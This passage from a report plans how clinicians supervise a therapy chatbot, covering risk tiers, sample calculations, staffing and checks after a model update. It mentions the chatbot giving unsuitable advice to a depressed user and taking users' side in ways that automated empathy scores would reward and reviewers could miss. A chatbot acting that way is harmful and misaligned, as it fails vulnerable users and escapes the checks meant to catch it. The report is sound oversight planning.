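| 2. Followed | PHQ-9 score above 20, or five points above the user's recent best; suicidal thoughts without a plan; two missed questionnaires; the first month after leaving a psychiatric hospital | The treating clinician reads the week's conversations and questionnaires | Alerts as at level 1; the treating clinician makes contact within two working days | Up if a level 3 sign appears; down after four weeks if the clinician agrees |
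| 3. Urgent | A suicidal plan or intent, or signs of mania or psychosis, once a clinician has read the alert and agrees | Every conversation, daily | A phone call within an hour; the emergency contact or local crisis team if the user can't be reached within two more | Down to level 2 after a full assessment and two weeks without the signs |

Most of these conditions come from services that already treat people online. At MindSpot, an Australian online clinic, therapists try to contact patients who report a suicidal plan or intention, or whose PHQ-9 score rises by more than five points or goes above 20 (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015, *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals*). In the programme described in *Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, therapists phone clients after a rise of five points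 or more, any suicidal thoughts or a week without logging in.

The 15-minute limit is demanding but possible. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe software that picks out crisis messages at Cerebral, a US telehealth company. Once it was running, specialists typically triaged these messages 8 to 13 minutes after patients sent them, down from more than nine hours. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes.

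These levels only add help, unlike the risk categories that NICE advises against, so a user at level 1 still has alerts and their usual appointments. *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* shows the danger of a cut-off that withholds help. In that study of young people, a participant who rated their urge to kill themselves at 5 out of 10 counted as "None/Low" risk and received only the standard list of crisis resources.

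The plan also does not combine everything into one urgency score. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-tier score of this kind for supervising human therapists. The paper's system identified risk correctly in only 14 of 22 test sessions.

### Three users

Colin is 44 and has mild anxiety about flying. He uses the chatbot three times a week for ten weeks and stays at level 1. If clinicians read 750 of the clinic's conversations at random each week, they have about a 53% chance of reading at least one of his 30. Nobody follows him individually, which seems reasonable as long as the alerts work.

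Denise is being treated for depression. In her fourth week, her PHQ-9 score rises by exactly five points, from 11 to 16, which would prompt a call under the second programme's rule but not under MindSpot's. The plan uses the lower threshold, so she moves to level 2. Her therapist reads the week's conversations and finds that the chatbot has been recommending early nights, even though Denise has almost stopped getting out of bed. The therapist phones her the next day and brings her appointment forward.

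Two weeks later, Denise reports suicidal thoughts but no plan. She and her therapist write a safety plan naming the people she will contact if the thoughts get worse. By week ten her score is 9, and the therapist moves her back to level 1. The supervision plan compares each score with her recent best because a rule that used only the previous score would miss a steady decline of one point a week.

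Tom also has depression, and his PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 3, so by that measure he has recovered. But at 2.10 one morning he writes that he has slept three hours a night all week, has never felt better and is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The software flags possible mania, and the duty clinician reads the conversation and phones him. He moves to level 3, and his treating clinician sees him that day and decides whether he should keep using the chatbot. A detector that looked only for suicidal language would have left him at level 1.

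Utah treats mania similarly in its agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system must hand a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality or signs of mania. But according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours". If that means office hours, a review requested on Friday evening might not reach the queue until Wednesday, which would be much too late for Tom.

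### Reading every conversation

Each clinician in the plan spends 30 hours a week on review and the rest on meetings, notes and training. Reading all 30,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 83 clinicians.

Five minutes is also optimistic. In Graupensperger and colleagues' pilot of the Spring Health chatbot, a typical session had about 22 exchanges, which would leave a reader 13 seconds for each. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rating individual chatbot replies took a median of 22 minutes for 16 exchanges. Rating is slower than reading, but at that pace even a conversation of ten exchanges would take nearly 14 minutes, and the clinic would need about 230 clinicians.

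Approving the AI's work may not save much time either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients by text and drafts notes and a message for a physician to edit and approve. In simulated general medical cases, the physician's review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation. Editing improved the quality of the diagnosis in 7% of cases and made it worse in 22%.

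### Alerts and a sample

The detector in the earlier clinic example raised 545 alerts, which the plan treats as a week's total. At 15 minutes each, including any phone call, reviewing them would take about 136 hours, the weekly work of 4.5 clinicians.

Published figures suggest the real number could be far lower. In the Spring Health pilot, 8% of participants set off an alert in two weeks, equivalent to 400 a week among 10,000 users. Swaminathan and colleagues' results imply roughly 820 alerts in a month from about 33,000 Cerebral patients, or fewer than 60 a week per 10,000. But those patients sent only about three messages each that month, and chatbot users write much more.

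The threshold for contacting participants also matters. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of studies that repeatedly asked people about suicidal thoughts, describes one team that contacted 32% of its adolescent participants within four weeks. In another study, fewer than 1% of responses led to contact.

Alerts won't reveal most of the chatbot's own mistakes, so clinicians also need to read a sample. If a share *p* of conversations contains a failure, the chance that *n* random conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that must equal 0.05, which gives:

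*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, the random sample needs about 3,000 conversations (*n*), which take 250 hours to read. If software selects conversations in which failures are four times as common, *n* falls to about 750 and reading takes 62 hours. To handle the alerts as well, the clinic would need about 13 clinicians with the random sample or 7 with the selected one.

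That is far less staffing than 83 clinicians, but it provides a different kind of protection. At one failure per 1,000 conversations, the chatbot fails about 30 times a week. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three of those failures, enough to prompt a fix but too few to protect most of the users affected.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians notice every failure they read. If they catch 70%, as in the earlier example with planted errors, they would need to read about 4,300 random conversations, which would take 357 hours. The fourfold figure is slightly too high because Grow Therapy compared flagged conversations with unflagged ones rather than with all conversations. If the software flagged a tenth of conversations, failures would be about three times as common among them as overall, and clinicians would need to read about 970 selected conversations.

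The formula doesn't depend on the size of the service, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah prescribing pilot that reviews a random sample of about 10% of renewals after physicians have checked the first 250 in each drug class. In this clinic, 10% happens to be the 3,000 conversations the formula requires. A service a tenth of the size would read only 300, and that sample would have about a 26% chance of including a failure.

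### Why part of the sample must be random

With a selected sample, clinicians can find failures only in the conversations the software picks out. If the software scores agreement as empathy, conversations in which the chatbot takes the user's side will score well, and clinicians will rarely see them. Suppose clinicians find three failures a week in the selected sample in March and none in April. The chatbot may have improved, or it may have started making mistakes that the software doesn't detect. Reading randomly chosen conversations can help the clinic tell which.

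The plan therefore has clinicians read 750 selected and 750 random conversations a week. This takes 125 hours, which brings the weekly total, including alerts, to 261 hours, or the work of about nine clinicians. One week's random conversations have only about a 53% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000, but four weeks' worth reaches the 3,000 needed for a 95% chance. The clinic accepts finding such failures more slowly because it needs four fewer clinicians than it would with 3,000 random conversations every week.

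The selected half should concentrate on low-scoring conversations that didn't set off an alert. Scult and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to judge a low-scoring conversation problematic if Grow Therapy's live safety system had already intervened.

The clinic could estimate how often the chatbot fails from the random half alone, or from both halves if it gives each conversation a weight that reflects its chance of selection. Without the weights, the selected half would inflate the estimate.

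*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested a related method by using 200 human checks to estimate a language model's score on a large exam. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when the number of checks was proportional to the size of each confidence group, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. That model got about a fifth of its answers wrong, so the result is little evidence of how precisely a clinic could measure failures that occur once in 1,000 conversations.

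A clinic could reasonably start with the half-and-half split, because more elaborate designs may not save much work. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that focusing human review mainly on material that automated scoring judges inaccurately would reduce the number of human reviews by at most 12.9% in its example.

### What more false alarms would cost

The detector raises 545 alerts if it wrongly flags 1% of the users who are not in danger. The table shows what happens if it wrongly flags a higher percentage but still catches 450 of the 500 users in danger.

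| Users wrongly flagged | Alerts a week | Hours on alerts | Clinicians with 750 selected | Clinicians with 750 selected and 750 random | Clinicians with 3,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 545 | 136 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 5% | 925 | 231 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 350 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

Even at 10%, the plan needs far fewer clinicians than reading everything would. The greater danger is that people who open 1,400 alerts a week, two-thirds of them false, will start closing them too quickly.

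Some extra false alarms are worth accepting if the detector then misses fewer people. Clinicians, managers and data scientists at Cerebral agreed to treat one missed crisis as being as bad as 20 false alarms. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would find 25 more of the 500 people in danger, which by that standard would justify up to 500 more false alarms. Handling all 500 would take 125 hours a week, or the time of about four more clinicians. If a clinic keeps the lower sensitivity because it can't afford to hire them, it should say so.

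Alerts also vary greatly in how long they take. A clinician can dismiss an obvious false alarm in a minute, but an urgent referral at MindSpot took a therapist about three hours, including calls to the patient, supervisors and local services. Ten such referrals a week would occupy another clinician. MindSpot made far fewer. In the year that Nielssen and colleagues studied, three of its 2,599 treatment patients had an urgent referral during their course. It made another 48 at initial assessment, so a clinic should expect more of this work when many new users join.

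### Nights and individual follow-up

Total hours of work are a poor guide to staffing a night rota. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one clinician on duty at all times takes 5.6 clinicians working 30 hours each. The 545 alerts would keep the clinician on duty busy for about 49 minutes of every hour. If alerts arrived at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 32 minutes, twice the plan's limit.

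Keeping two clinicians on duty at all times would require about 11 clinicians in total. The average wait would fall to a few minutes, and the clinicians on duty could read the sample between alerts. A clinic with only 60 alerts a week could manage with one person on duty, but it could not reduce the night team in proportion to the alerts.

These totals exclude the treating clinicians' work at levels 2 and 3. Reading one user's three conversations a week takes 15 minutes, the same time the online CBT programme allowed for each email to a client. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) reports a median of 146 minutes per patient over about ten weeks across 54 studies of guided treatment, or about 15 minutes a week.

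But most of those studies counted only direct contact and work on the platform. Brunner and colleagues asked nine therapists at a Norwegian clinic to record a typical week. The therapists spent about 15 minutes per patient on the platform and 40 minutes elsewhere, mainly on interviews, records and meetings.

If 500 users were at level 2 for 15 minutes a week each, and 50 were at level 3 for an hour each, following them would take 175 hours a week, or the time of about six clinicians. At 55 minutes each, the level 2 users alone would take about 458 hours, more than all the alerts and sampling. Patients would need much of this care with or without a chatbot, but the clinic still has to find the time. If its therapists are already fully booked, moving people to level 2 identifies those who are getting worse without getting them more care.

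At the $72 an hour assumed earlier for a clinician, the two-person rota would cost about $126 per user a year. Following users at levels 2 and 3 would raise that to about $190, more than the $144 Limbic can receive for a Medicare patient's first year. Reading everything would cost about $936.

### After a model update

An update can bring back a mistake that the clinic has already fixed, so the plan temporarily increases supervision after an update. Utah's agreement with Legion is a useful model. Physicians review the AI's first 250 prescription renewals before they go to the pharmacy and must agree with more than 98% of its decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after they have gone to the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99%, which allows at most nine, before moving to monthly random samples.

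Holding back a chatbot's replies in the same way would make users wait, so clinicians would instead first read 250 test conversations with the new version, including some based on past failures such as missed mania. The clinic would then give the new version to a tenth of its users, all at level 1, and clinicians would read 1,000 of their conversations within a working day. The other users would keep the old version for comparison.

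These two steps take about 104 hours. The two-person rota has roughly 75 spare hours a week, so it could just about cover them over two weeks, but the clinic should bring in extra staff if alerts also rise.

An agreement score would be hard to use for therapy, so the plan stops the release if the new version even once misses a suicidal plan or encourages someone who seems manic. Passing is weak reassurance, because a version that fails in 3 of every 1,000 conversations could still complete 1,000 without a failure.

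Once everyone has the new version, clinicians would double the random sample to 1,500 conversations a week for four weeks. This would take another 62 hours a week, or about two more clinicians. Those 6,000 conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 2,000.

The clinic can do this only if it knows about the update. Its contract should require the developer to give notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the risk detector, and to keep the old version available until the checks are finished.
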